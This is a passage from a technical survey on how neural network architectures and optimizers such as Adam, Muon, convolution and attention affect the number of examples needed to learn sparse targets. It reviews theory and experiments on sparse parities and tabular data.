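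|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, ±1 inputs | log d | d | One pass of gradient descent on a wide two-layer network (Abbe and colleagues, 2022) |
| XOR of two ±1 inputs | log d | d | Standard batch training of both layers (Glasgow) |
| Product of k ≥ 2 Gaussian inputs | k log(d/k) | d^(k−1) | Training one layer at a time, in known coordinates (Abbe and colleagues, 2023) |
| Polynomial of a dense weighted sum | d | d | Two gradient steps on each batch (Chen and colleagues) |
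| Function of a dense weighted sum, generative exponent s* | d | d^max(s*/2, 1) | Averaged gradients from perturbed weights (Chen and colleagues) |
| Polynomial of a k-sparse weighted sum, information exponent q* | k log(d/k) | k^q* | Pruning, then gradient training (Vural and Erdogdu) |
| Function of a k-sparse weighted sum, generative exponent s* | k log(d/k) | k^s* | Averaged gradients from sparse perturbations (Chen and colleagues) |
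| Function of N hidden variables, each measured by many inputs | log d or fewer | A power of log d | One step on the first layer, then training of the second (Cornacchia and Massoulié) |

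## Theory: which architectures and optimizers escape the lower bounds

The lower bounds for rotation-invariant learners cover a fully connected network that starts from Gaussian weights and trains by gradient descent. Many practical networks use other optimizers, and most image and language models begin with other kinds of layers. The bounds still apply after such a change only if the learner remains rotation-invariant. Even a learner that isn't rotation-invariant may need just as many samples to find a sparse target.

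### Ingredients of a practical network

The proof for fully connected networks allows any activation function, normalisation or optimizer in the later layers. It depends on how the inputs, the first-layer weights and their updates behave under rotation. The table applies this test to common design choices.

| Ingredient | Keeps rotation invariance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian starting weights with equal variance | Yes | Their density depends only on the length of the weight vector |
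| Independent uniform starting weights | No | They fill a cube, which changes when rotated |
| L2 penalty or weight decay | Yes | It shrinks all weights by the same factor |
| SGD, with or without momentum | Yes | Gradients rotate with the inputs |
| Clipping the gradient to a maximum length | Yes | Rotation preserves length |
| Adam, SignGD, diagonal Adagrad | No | Each weight has its own step size |
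| Muon on the first layer | Yes | Its step rotates with the gradient |
| Subtracting each input's mean | Yes | The means rotate with the data |
| Dividing each input by its standard deviation | No | The scaling acts on the original coordinates |
| Convolution | No | Each filter reads a patch of neighbouring inputs |
| Attention | Not for rotations that mix positions | It gives each position its own score |

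Some of these exceptions are minor. Uniform starting weights, for example, break exact invariance but still treat all inputs alike, so they give no information about which inputs are relevant. The exceptions involving optimizers and architectures need a closer look.

### Adam and its relatives

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by −ηm/√(v + ε), where η is the step size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages include only the current gradient and ε is negligible, Adam reduces to SignGD, which moves every weight by η in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient.

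Suppose the gradient has length 1 and lies along one of 1,024 inputs. SignGD then changes one weight by η. If a rotation spreads the same gradient evenly over all the inputs, SignGD changes every weight by η, and the step is √1,024 = 32 times as long.

Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) state the general result in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the loss function and the starting point also rotates its path. SGD has this property, while Adam and SignGD are only permutation-equivariant, meaning that their paths follow a reordering of the coordinates but generally not a rotation. The paper also considers AdaSGD, a rotation-equivariant optimizer that divides the whole gradient by a single number based on its average squared entry.

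Warmuth and colleagues note that the full-matrix versions of Adagrad and Adam, which use a matrix of products between gradient entries, are rotation-invariant. Practitioners use the diagonal versions, which keep only the squared entries and are not rotation-invariant.

Some methods restore rotational equivariance. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) studies a method that estimates the main directions of the gradients and then runs Adam in those coordinates. The paper proves that the trained network's predictions follow any rotation of the data, and it extends the analysis to the related optimizers Shampoo and SOAP. Such methods can make training less sensitive to the choice of coordinates, but the lower bounds for sparse targets apply again where the equivariance is exact.

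An optimizer can cancel the benefit of an asymmetry in the architecture. In continuous time, natural gradient descent takes the same path however the model is parameterised. Warmuth and colleagues point out that it therefore performs no better on a spindly network than on a fully connected one, and that the lower bounds apply to it on both.

### How much Adam relies on its coordinates

Xie and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 with Adam on its usual loss and on a randomly rotated version. Adam was much slower on the rotated loss, where it was slower even than AdaSGD. Any explanation of Adam's advantage must therefore involve a property of the loss that depends on the coordinates.

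In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) tested which rotations affect Adam's training. At each step they computed the gradient, rotated it, used Adam to compute an update, and rotated the update back. A random rotation of all parameters together slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small vision transformer. It had little effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

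Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same unit caused no significant slowdown in any of the three models, and GPT-2 improved slightly. This test is the closest to rotating a layer's inputs, which also mixes only weights leading into the same unit. The result suggests that Adam's speed on these models does not come from exploiting individual inputs. Adam might still gain speed that way on tables with many irrelevant columns, and both papers measured training speed, not the number of examples needed for a given accuracy.

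Adam trained GPT-2 faster than in the usual coordinates when Maes and colleagues rotated each layer into coordinates from the singular value decomposition of its gradient, which they recomputed every 200 steps.

### Muon

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. According to Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, its adopters include the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Let W be the first-layer weights, with one column per unit, and let G be their gradient. Muon accumulates a momentum matrix M ← μM + G, where μ is a constant, and decomposes it as M = PSQᵀ. Here P and Q have orthonormal columns, and S is a diagonal matrix of positive singular values. Muon then discards S and updates the weights by

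W ← W − ηPQᵀ.

The step has the same strength in every direction that the gradient contains, whether the gradient there was strong or weak.

Whether a first layer trained this way stays rotation-invariant follows from the induction for gradient descent, with one new step. The argument is a derivation from the update rule, not a published theorem about networks:

1. If the inputs and the weights rotate by U, the first-layer sums do not change, and the gradient becomes UG. Since momentum only adds up gradients, it becomes UM.
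2. The decomposition of UM is (UP)SQᵀ, because UP still has orthonormal columns. Muon's step is therefore UPQᵀ, the original step rotated by U.
3. The new weights are UW − ηUPQᵀ = U(W − ηPQᵀ), so the two runs still match.

In practice Muon avoids the exact decomposition, which is expensive. *NorMuon* (2025) gives the usual approximation. It divides M by its overall length to get X and then repeats

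X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

about five times with fixed numbers a, b and c. Replacing X with UX turns XXᵀ into UXXᵀUᵀ, and since UᵀU is the identity matrix, each term on the right becomes U times its old value. The symmetry is therefore exact for the approximation as well, apart from rounding errors.

*Muon-C* (2026) supports the central step of the derivation by showing that changing the basis of the rows and columns with unitary matrices, which include rotations, cannot alter Muon's direction. *AF-Muon* (2026) cautions that a symmetric update rule does not by itself make the whole network symmetric. The derivation also needs a fully connected first layer and rotationally symmetric starting weights. Under these conditions, the lower bounds for sparse targets apply to Muon as they do to SGD.

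Common training recipes do not meet the conditions, because Muon was designed for hidden layers and practitioners usually train the embedding and output layers with AdamW, a version of Adam. The symmetry breaks at the first layer if AdamW trains that layer, but holds if Muon trains it and AdamW trains the rest.

For a linear model with one output, Muon without momentum takes steps of fixed length along the gradient. In the orthogonal regression problem, it follows the same straight line towards the least-squares solution as gradient descent, and learns signal and noise at the same relative rate.

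### Broken symmetry without a preference for few inputs

Symmetry does not prevent Adam from learning sparse targets quickly. The symmetrisation argument of Warmuth and colleagues also applies to groups other than rotations. A learner that is only permutation-equivariant can do no better than the best learner on a problem whose inputs have been secretly reordered. If one input among 1,024 is relevant, reordering leaves only 1,024 candidates, so a learner can still find the relevant one by elimination.

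Adam and Adagrad do not use this freedom well. Warmuth and colleagues solved the continuous-time path of diagonal Adagrad for the noisy orthogonal regression problem. Its equations are

dw/dt = −g/√G and dG/dt = βg²,

where g is the gradient for a weight, G is its accumulated squared gradient, and β is a constant.

Suppose G starts near zero. Early in training g hardly changes, so G is about βg²t and the weight's speed is 1/√(βt), which doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. All weights therefore move at the same speed at first, and a weight whose least-squares value is s reaches it in a time proportional to s². With 8,192 examples, an irrelevant weight with a least-squares value of 0.033 reaches that value about 900 times sooner than the relevant weight reaches its value of 1.

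Early stopping does not help Adagrad, because the irrelevant weights have settled at their noisy values by the time the relevant weight has grown much beyond 0.1. Adagrad's excess risk never falls below about 0.125, the level of least squares, while early stopping brings gradient descent to 0.11 and a spindly network to about 0.001. In two-dimensional plots by Warmuth and colleagues, Adagrad's path curves away from the sparse target.

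Adagrad and the spindly network both give each weight its own step size. The spindly network takes larger steps for weights that are already large, whereas Adagrad takes larger steps for weights whose past gradients were small, which in this problem are the irrelevant ones. Warmuth and colleagues report the same bias for Adam. SignGD moves all weights at constant speed, so the time a weight takes to reach s is proportional to s.

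DePavia and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang, Zou and Cao about linear classifiers on separable data. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, Adam converges to the direction with the largest L∞ margin, whereas gradient descent maximises the L2 margin. The margin is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training examples, and the L∞ version limits only the largest absolute weight, so the other weights can grow to the same size without exceeding the limit.

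Linear programming shows that with 20 examples and 1,024 inputs, some L∞ solution is dense, with at least 1,005 weights at the maximum size. The corresponding L1 problem, which limits the sum of absolute weights, has a solution with at most 20 nonzero weights. Adam's bias is thus nearly the opposite of an L1 penalty's.

*AF-Muon* gives a similar example, a variant of Muon that caps the size of each entry of an update at c. When the cap is active, an update along a single coordinate has squared length c², while an evenly spread rotation of it can have the full squared length d. The rule depends on the coordinates, but it makes sparse updates smaller than dense ones.

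### Strong and weak features

Adam and Muon both speed up learning along directions with weak gradients. This hurts when the weak gradients are noise but can help when they come from a real feature. Recent experiments have given conflicting results about which effect matters more.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a two-class problem in which one class is a Gaussian cluster on the left and the other is two Gaussian clusters on the right, one above the other. The first input nearly separates the classes. The second adds a little information, so the best boundary is bent. They proved that, with unlimited data and two inputs, gradient descent aligns all units of a two-layer ReLU network with the first input and so learns a straight boundary. SignGD also uses the second input and learns a bent boundary, because taking the sign makes the weak gradient as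 large as the strong one.

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimizers on six image and text datasets with spurious features, which predict the label in training but not in some test groups. In Waterbirds, the background usually indicates the type of bird. Adam outperformed SGD on all six datasets. Vasudeva and colleagues add that a bias towards simple features can also help.

DePavia and colleagues repeated the cluster experiment with 10,000 examples and rotated the data by π/32, or about 5.6 degrees. Adam and SignGD then learned a straight boundary that was further from the best one than the boundary gradient descent learned. The rotation mixes part of the strong gradient into the weak one. Once that part determines the weak gradient's sign for every unit, SignGD moves all the units along the same diagonal. The theorem that predicts this covers any angle that is not a multiple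 of 90 degrees, but it holds only for suitable cluster positions at each angle, and small angles also require low noise. The experiment did not meet these conditions but still produced the predicted boundary.

The effect on accuracy follows from the cluster positions. Gradient descent's straight boundary misclassifies about 0.3% of examples, so a bent boundary can improve accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. After the rotation, the diagonal boundary misclassifies about 3%. In this example, unfavourable coordinates can reduce Adam's accuracy much more than favourable ones can improve it.

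Dragutinović and colleagues questioned the claim that a bias towards simple features is harmful when some features are spurious. They trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding to each training image one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. They then tested it on images without the pixel, or with a misleading one, to see which feature it used. The network relied on the digit's shape for longer when trained with SGD than with Muon. By the end of training, it still relied more on the shape than on the pixel with SGD, whereas with Muon it relied more on the pixel.

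SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. This can reconcile the result with that of Vasudeva and colleagues, whose datasets may contain spurious features that are easier to learn than the real ones.

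In deep linear networks, gradient descent from small weights learns the components of the target one after another, and a component with singular value s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon without momentum learns all components at the same speed and completes each in time proportional to √s. If one component's singular value is a tenth of another's, gradient descent takes ten times as long to learn it, while the simplified Muon takes about a third as long.

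Sequential learning can reveal shared structure. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues connected seven input sources to seven output sources through a common linear layer and trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The same simple rule applied to every pair. SGD found a rank-4 solution that also worked on the 35 unseen pairs, whereas the simplified Muon found a higher-rank solution that did not. SGD's preference here is for few directions, which is compatible with rotation invariance and does not imply a preference for few inputs.

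Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and language models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text. They tuned each optimizer by the same procedure. The networks trained with Muon did better on corrupted inputs and after adaptation to new tasks. Their internal activations also had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread information over more directions.

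Ruan and colleagues regard a high rank as useful for new tasks, while Dragutinović and colleagues found it alongside memorisation. The two findings need not conflict, because a new image task may depend on directions that were of little use for predicting the original labels, whereas the seven-source problem has a single rule of rank 4. None of these experiments measured how the number of examples needed to find a few relevant inputs grows with the number of irrelevant ones.

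### Convolution

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at each position of the input. No change to the filter's weights can undo a rotation that mixes distant positions, so the induction behind the lower bounds fails. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses this to prove a large gap in sample efficiency between convolutional and fully-connected networks on a single task.

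Suppose the inputs are d independent standard Gaussians, and the label indicates whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. Any rotation-invariant learner needs on the order of d² examples. After a secret rotation, the learner has to identify the d/2-dimensional subspace that corresponds to the first half, and specifying that subspace takes about d²/4 numbers. Each label provides at most one bit, so the learner needs about d²/4 examples, or roughly 262,000 for d = 1,024, ignoring constants.

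A suitable convolutional network needs a number of examples that does not depend on d. In the simplest case, the network has a filter of width one, squares the filter's outputs, and averages them over each half of the input. It then combines the two averages with trained weights, so it only has to learn a linear classifier on two numbers.

This advantage assumes Gaussian inputs, a squaring activation and an architecture that already divides the input into the right halves. It comes from sharing weights across positions rather than from sparsity, since the label depends on all d inputs.

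Convolution alone does not help a network find one relevant position. If a single filter of width one feeds a fully connected layer with no nonlinearity in between, that layer receives every input multiplied by the same number. With Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent, the network is still rotation-invariant, so the lower bounds still apply.

Li, Zhang and Arora also proved that convolutional networks can need fewer examples than permutation-equivariant learners, such as Adam on a fully connected network. In their example, exactly two of the d inputs equal 1, and the label depends on whether those two are adjacent or have one position between them. A permutation-equivariant learner performs equally well when the inputs are reordered, so it cannot exploit knowledge of which inputs are neighbours and needs order d examples. A convolutional network can learn to recognise the two patterns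 at any position from a few examples.

### Attention

Attention is closer to selecting a few inputs. A transformer receives a sequence of T tokens, each represented by a vector. An attention head computes a score s_t for each position and turns the scores into positive weights e^(s_t)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_T)) that sum to 1. It then outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, the output depends almost entirely on those positions.

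Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022) proved in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* that when a self-attention head's weight matrices have limited norms, the number of examples sufficient to learn a sparse function with it grows only with the logarithm of the context length T. The argument resembles the one for L1 penalties. If two heads' scores differ by at most ε at every position, their attention weights differ by at most about 2ε in total, however long the sequence is. The proof therefore only has to bound the largest of the T score differences, not their sum. As a result, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable heads, which determines how many examples are sufficient, grows only with log T.

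The limit on the norms must allow weights large enough to concentrate attention on a few positions. To put 99% of the attention on three out of 1,024 positions, their scores must exceed the others by about 10.4. With about a million positions, the required gap is 17.4. This gap grows with log T, so longer contexts need somewhat larger weights, which adds further logarithmic factors to the bound.

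The theorem also assumes tokens of limited length and applies to the network that best fits the training data. It does not show that gradient descent finds this network. The functions it covers include sparse parities, which are hard to learn by gradient training.

Attention also breaks the symmetry only between positions. Suppose we apply the same rotation U to every token's vector. The matrices that compute scores and outputs are fully connected to these vectors, so if they start from Gaussian weights and train with SGD, they can rotate with them, by the same induction as before. A transformer trained this way has a built-in advantage for a concept that depends on three of 1,024 tokens, but not for one that depends on three of the 1,024 coordinates of a single token.

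*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to average the tokens at a few positions specified in the input. The transformer learns to use the positions it is given, so it does not have to discover a fixed set of relevant positions from labels. The paper's lower bound for fully connected networks applies to the size they need, not the number of examples.

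## Controlled experiments on synthetic sparse tasks

The proofs leave out constant factors, and many analyse simplified forms of training. Experiments on synthetic data provide numerical results for ordinary training. Researchers who generate the data know which inputs are relevant, so they can check whether a network has found them, and they can vary d, k, n and the network's width one at a time. Most of these experiments use sparse parities, where no group of fewer than k inputs correlates with the label.

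### Parities with unlimited examples

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained small networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. Their 15 main designs included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 units, single units with a zigzag or sinusoidal activation, and networks that multiply k weighted sums together. They combined each design with three types of starting weights, three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. A transformer and two-layer networks with only k units also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16.

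In almost all designs, the error stayed near 50% for most of the training and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues analysed this pattern in a simplified network. It splits the inputs into k groups with one relevant input in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. All weights start at +1 or −1. With unlimited data, the irrelevant weights have an expected gradient of zero and stay where they are. If the relevant weights start with a positive product, they all grow in absolute value at the rate

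dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 4, v therefore reaches a given value after a fraction 1 − 1/v² of the time it takes to become infinite. With 1,024 inputs, each group also has 255 irrelevant weights, whose contributions typically add up to about 16 in absolute value, far more than a relevant weight of 1. In a normal approximation, the error is still 49% when v reaches 7.8, 98.4% of the way through training, and falls to 0.5% when v reaches 48, at 99.96%. The relevant weights grow throughout, but accuracy barely changes until they outweigh the noise from the irrelevant ones.

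Barak and colleagues saw the same growth in ordinary networks, where the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose during the flat stretch. A relevant weight drifts in one direction, so its distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, while an irrelevant weight moves at random and its distance grows only with the square root of that number. They also computed the gap between the expected gradients of relevant and irrelevant weights. In a network with a single sinusoidal unit, this gap tended to widen during training.

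These measurements are evidence against the idea that gradient descent finds the right inputs by chance. A random search would be most likely to succeed on its first attempts, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar times, even when they trained on different examples.

The main problem with using these experiments to study sample efficiency is that every step used fresh examples, so the number of steps and the number of examples increased together. A run of 100,000 steps with batches of 1,024 uses about 102 million examples, but about 25 are enough to identify four relevant inputs among 30 by elimination. The tasks are also small. With 10 inputs there are 1,024 possible examples, and one random batch of 1,024 contains about 63% of them.

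In a smaller set of runs, Barak and colleagues reused a fixed dataset, and a network with 100 units learned from far fewer than dᵏ examples. The network often fitted the training set first and predicted new examples correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Weight decay reduced the number of examples needed, but too much weight decay made training fail.

### Fixed datasets: examples, width, time and luck

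Edelman, Goel and colleagues, in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (2023), separated examples from steps with about 200,000 training runs. They first extended the statistical-query bound for parities to four resources. If

parameters × steps × examples ≤ δ · C(d,k)/2,

approximately, then for some parity, training learns nothing about the target with probability at least 1 − δ. A researcher can therefore make up for a small dataset with a larger network, longer training, or repeated attempts that each have a small chance of success. Edelman and colleagues call the last of these luck.

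The bound is too loose to predict results at the sizes tested. For three relevant inputs among 100, C(d,k)/2 is about 81,000. A network with 10 units has about 1,000 parameters, so one step on 1,000 examples already exceeds the bound. In the experiments, no network learned this parity from 1,000 examples, even with up to 100,000 units and 100,000 steps.

The main experiment trained two-layer ReLU networks to compute the parity of three or four relevant inputs out of 50 to 300. Widths ranged from 10 to 100,000 units and datasets from 100 to a million examples, with 50 runs at each setting. A run counted as a success if its error on new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. The table gives the success rates for three relevant inputs out of 100. "Standard" starting weights are small random numbers for every input, while "sparse" ones connect each unit to two randomly chosen inputs.

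| Width | 2,000 examples, standard | 2,000 examples, sparse | 3,000 examples, standard | 3,000 examples, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 26% | 42% |
| 3,000 | 4% | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Wider networks did better at every dataset size, apart from differences small enough to be due to chance. Judging by parameter count alone, one would expect the opposite, since a network with 100,000 units has ten million first-layer weights and could easily memorise 3,000 examples. According to the theory of Singh and colleagues, networks this wide may need extra regularisation. All the runs used weight decay, which may have provided it.

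Barak and colleagues had found no comparable benefit from width. The number of training steps needed levelled off as they widened networks to as many as three million units. But they used fresh examples throughout, so even an average unit eventually received enough data to detect the signal. With a fixed dataset, most units never receive enough, but a wide network is more likely to contain a few that can detect the signal from the data available.

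More examples did not always help. Networks with 10 units learned the same parity in 56% of runs with 10,000 examples, 4% with 30,000 and 50% with a million. Edelman and colleagues do not explain this dip, but they found that its position depends on the strength of weight decay and that it disappears in wider networks.

### Why sparse starting weights help

A short calculation shows why a unit that starts with weight on two of the three relevant inputs has such an advantage. Suppose that y = x₁x₂x₃ and that a ReLU unit starts with weights of 1 on x₁ and x₂, zero on all other inputs, and a slightly negative bias. The unit is active only when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, which happens a quarter of the time, and y then equals x₃. The average that drives the weight on x₃ is therefore 1/4 regardless of the number of inputs, while the averages for the irrelevant inputs are zero. With 400 examples, each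 average has a random error of about 0.025, so the signal is ten times the error.

A unit that starts on any other pair has an expected gradient of zero for every input, so at first only noise moves it. With 100 inputs, 3 of the 4,950 possible pairs are lucky, so a network with 10,000 units starting on random pairs has about six lucky units. The network has about a million weights, but the largest of a million random errors is only about five times the typical size, so the lucky units' signal still stands out.

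This count predicts the results with 3,000 examples well. The chance that at least one unit starts on a lucky pair is 6% for a width of 100, 17% for 300 and 45% for 1,000, and the observed success rates were 6%, 16% and 42%. With 6,000 examples, however, 96% of the networks with 100 units succeeded, far more than the predicted 6%, so units without a lucky start can also learn if they have enough data.

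Starting each unit on more inputs makes it more likely to cover all k relevant ones, but it then needs more examples to detect them. If each unit starts on s inputs, with s greater than k, its chance of covering the relevant ones is roughly (s/d)ᵏ. A unit that covers them can detect them with about s^(k−1) examples, compared with d^(k−1) for a unit that starts on all the inputs. Edelman and colleagues proved that training succeeds for s greater than k when k is even. Their sample size has an extra factor of d², which they say truncating the gradients would remove. For s below k, they proved only that one gradient step creates a small group of units able to compute the parity, not that further training preserves this group. In the experiments, however, two inputs per unit worked best.

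They also tested directly whether learning depends on a few units with lucky starting weights. After training a network of 100 units on a five-input parity, they kept the five units with the largest weights, reset those weights to their starting values and retrained the five units alone. These five learned quickly with different random orders of examples, while most randomly chosen groups of five did not.

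Sparse starts helped most on the hardest problems. With four relevant inputs among 300, there are 331 million possible subsets. With standard starting weights, no run succeeded on any fixed dataset, even with a million examples. With sparse starts and 100,000 units, all 50 runs succeeded with 10,000 examples, though this is still hundreds of times the number that elimination needs.

Sparse starting weights break rotation invariance because they single out the original input coordinates. Like an L1 penalty, they therefore help only if the target is sparse in those coordinates. They do not keep the network sparse, since every weight can change during training.

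### Transformers on sparse Boolean functions

An attention head can concentrate on a few positions, so transformers might need fewer examples to learn sparse tasks. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal memory. Each input was a string of bits.

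Transformers trained on 30,000 examples of a parity of four bits out of 40 correctly predicted the parity of new strings. LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but did little better than guessing on new strings. However, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers did not. An LSTM can compute the full parity by updating one bit of memory at each position, but for the sparse parity it must learn which positions to ignore.

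Transformers also learned the four-bit parity perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. They did nearly as well on the majority vote of five bits among up to 200, and on copying a single bit among up to 700. With 10% of the labels wrong, transformers learned all ten random functions of five bits among 50, while LSTMs generally did poorly.

The smallest successful dataset for the four-bit parity had 2,500 examples, and every transformer overfitted with 1,000. Elimination would need about 27 examples. Transformers also failed to learn a parity of five bits out of 100, which has about 75 million possible subsets, compared with 91,390 for four out of 40. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not measure how the smallest sufficient dataset grows with the length of the string, so their results are compatible with the logarithmic bound for attention heads but do not test it.

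Bhattamishra and colleagues chose these tasks because of their sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random input bit changes the output. A function that depends on only k of d input bits has a sensitivity of at most k/d. Transformers with random weights tended to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs with random weights, and they also ended up with less sensitive functions after training on random labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that this does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parities. They also found no such difference between the networks trained on two sentiment datasets, and the two architectures performed similarly on versions of the sparse tasks with strings of varying length.

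A preference for low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes experiments with noise in the input bits instead of the labels. LSTMs generally failed, while transformers learned some functions but not others, and the paper attributes their failures to this preference. Input noise is especially damaging for parities. If each of four relevant bits is wrong 10% of the time, the correlation between the observed parity and the true label falls to 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces it only to 0.8.

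### Intermediate steps, curricula and distillation

The difficulty of learning a parity lies in finding the relevant inputs, so extra information about them can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. One way to provide it is to train a model to write out intermediate results before the answer, known as a chain of thought. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports experiments on strings of 100 bits, using a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Without intermediate steps, training exceeded the budget of examples once the parity involved four bits. With them, the model learned parities of 20 to 100 bits, and the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to k, the number of bits in the parity. Training on the same examples several times also helped.

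The reason is clearest when the intermediate steps are running products, z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₁x₂, z₃ = x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Multiplying two successive steps gives the newest relevant input (for example, z₃z₂ = x₃), so each step only requires finding the one input that matches a known value. For 20 relevant inputs among 100, elimination could find all of them from about 21 examples. However, writing these steps requires already knowing the relevant inputs, so the method doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to discover an unknown concept from its labels alone.

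A curriculum can instead change which inputs the network sees first. If each input is +1 three-quarters of the time, each relevant input in a three-bit parity has a covariance of 0.19 with the label, and each irrelevant one has a covariance of zero. A network can find the relevant inputs from these correlations and then train on balanced data. This requires control over the inputs, which a researcher with a fixed dataset does not have.

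Distillation can supply a curriculum without changing the inputs. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher network with 50,000 units on the parity of six out of 100 inputs. A student with 100 units then learned from the teacher's outputs. The teacher's accuracy jumped after about 10 million steps. During the jump, its outputs correlated with each of the six relevant inputs, but these correlations had faded by the end of training.

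Panigrahi and colleagues trained students first on one saved copy of the teacher, from before, during or after the jump, and then on the final teacher. Only the students that started with the copy from the middle of the jump reached 100% accuracy. That copy was less accurate than the final teacher but revealed more about which inputs mattered. The experiment converted the teacher's outputs to nearly hard labels, so the benefit did not come from soft labels.

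They also proved that this kind of distillation needs fewer examples than training on the final teacher, for which the statistical-query bound of order d^(k−1) still applies. Their theory guarantees correlations of order 1/k in the intermediate copy. If each correlation is 1/6, about 3,500 examples are enough to separate the six relevant inputs from the other 94 with probability 0.999, whereas d^(k−1) is 10 billion. Progressive distillation is useful for making a smaller copy of an existing model, but it doesn't reduce the data needed to train the teacher, which had already trained on fresh data for 10 million steps.

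### From parities to real tables

Parities are an extreme case. Of the 218 Boolean functions that depend on all three ±1 inputs, 208 have at least one input that correlates with the label. Among the other 10, only the parity and its negative also have no pair of inputs whose product correlates with the label. A network that needs thousands of examples to learn a parity may therefore need far fewer for a typical concept with the same number of relevant inputs.

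Independent inputs make the task easier in another way. After ten examples, an independent irrelevant input has only a 0.1% chance of remaining a candidate. If an irrelevant input instead agrees with the relevant one 95% of the time, as related columns in a medical record might, reducing that chance to 0.1% takes 135 examples. But Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that many correlated measurements of the same hidden variable can help.

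Edelman and colleagues therefore also tried wide networks and sparse starting weights on real data. They used 16 classification tasks from a benchmark that other researchers had built to compare neural networks with tree-based methods. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers and compared them with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They tried around 100 settings for each method and reported the median error over 100 runs. They repeated the comparison with only 10% or 1% of the training data. The counts and averages below come from their results for the best network and the best forest on each task.

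| Training data used | Tasks where the network had the lower error | Ties | Tasks where the forest had the lower error | Average error, networks | Average error, forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 1 | 8 | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 10 | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| 1% | 2 | 0 | 14 | 28.2% | 26.3% |

The networks' slightly lower average error on the full data depends on a single task, predicting forest cover type, where their error was 6.3% and the random forest's was 19.1%. The random forest did no better on that task with all the data than with a tenth of it, so its settings may not have suited such a large dataset. Many of the other differences are under one percentage point.

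Wider networks were almost always more sample-efficient, and sparse initialization sometimes helped, especially on the smallest training sets. But the forests' advantage over the networks grew as the training sets shrank, so these changes did not close the gap on small training sets, where sample efficiency matters most.

The benchmark is also a weak test of learning with many irrelevant inputs, because 15 of its 16 tasks have at most 55 inputs. The other task has 420 inputs but only 3,434 examples. The network had the lower error on that task at every training size, with 19.5% against 22.2% on all the data and 37.6% against 39.8% on 1% of it (about 31 examples).

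## Experiments with irrelevant inputs in tabular and image data

In real data, nobody knows exactly which inputs matter, and the inputs rarely have the symmetric distribution that the lower bounds for noisy labels assume. Researchers can still test the theory by modifying a real dataset and measuring how much each learner's accuracy changes.

Experiments can vary the number of inputs, d, while keeping the useful information nearly the same, by adding columns of random numbers or removing the columns that seem least useful. Extra noise columns should do little harm to a learner biased towards using few inputs, and more harm to one that treats all directions alike. Another test applies the same random rotation to every row. This loses no information, because the inverse rotation restores the original table, but it harms any learner that benefits from the original columns.

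### Trees and networks on 45 tables

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) ran both tests in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, which compares neural networks with tree-based methods. They collected 45 tabular datasets, from which Edelman and colleagues later took the 16 tasks they used to try sparse starting weights. Each dataset had at least ten times as many examples as inputs, and the main comparison used at most 10,000 training examples.

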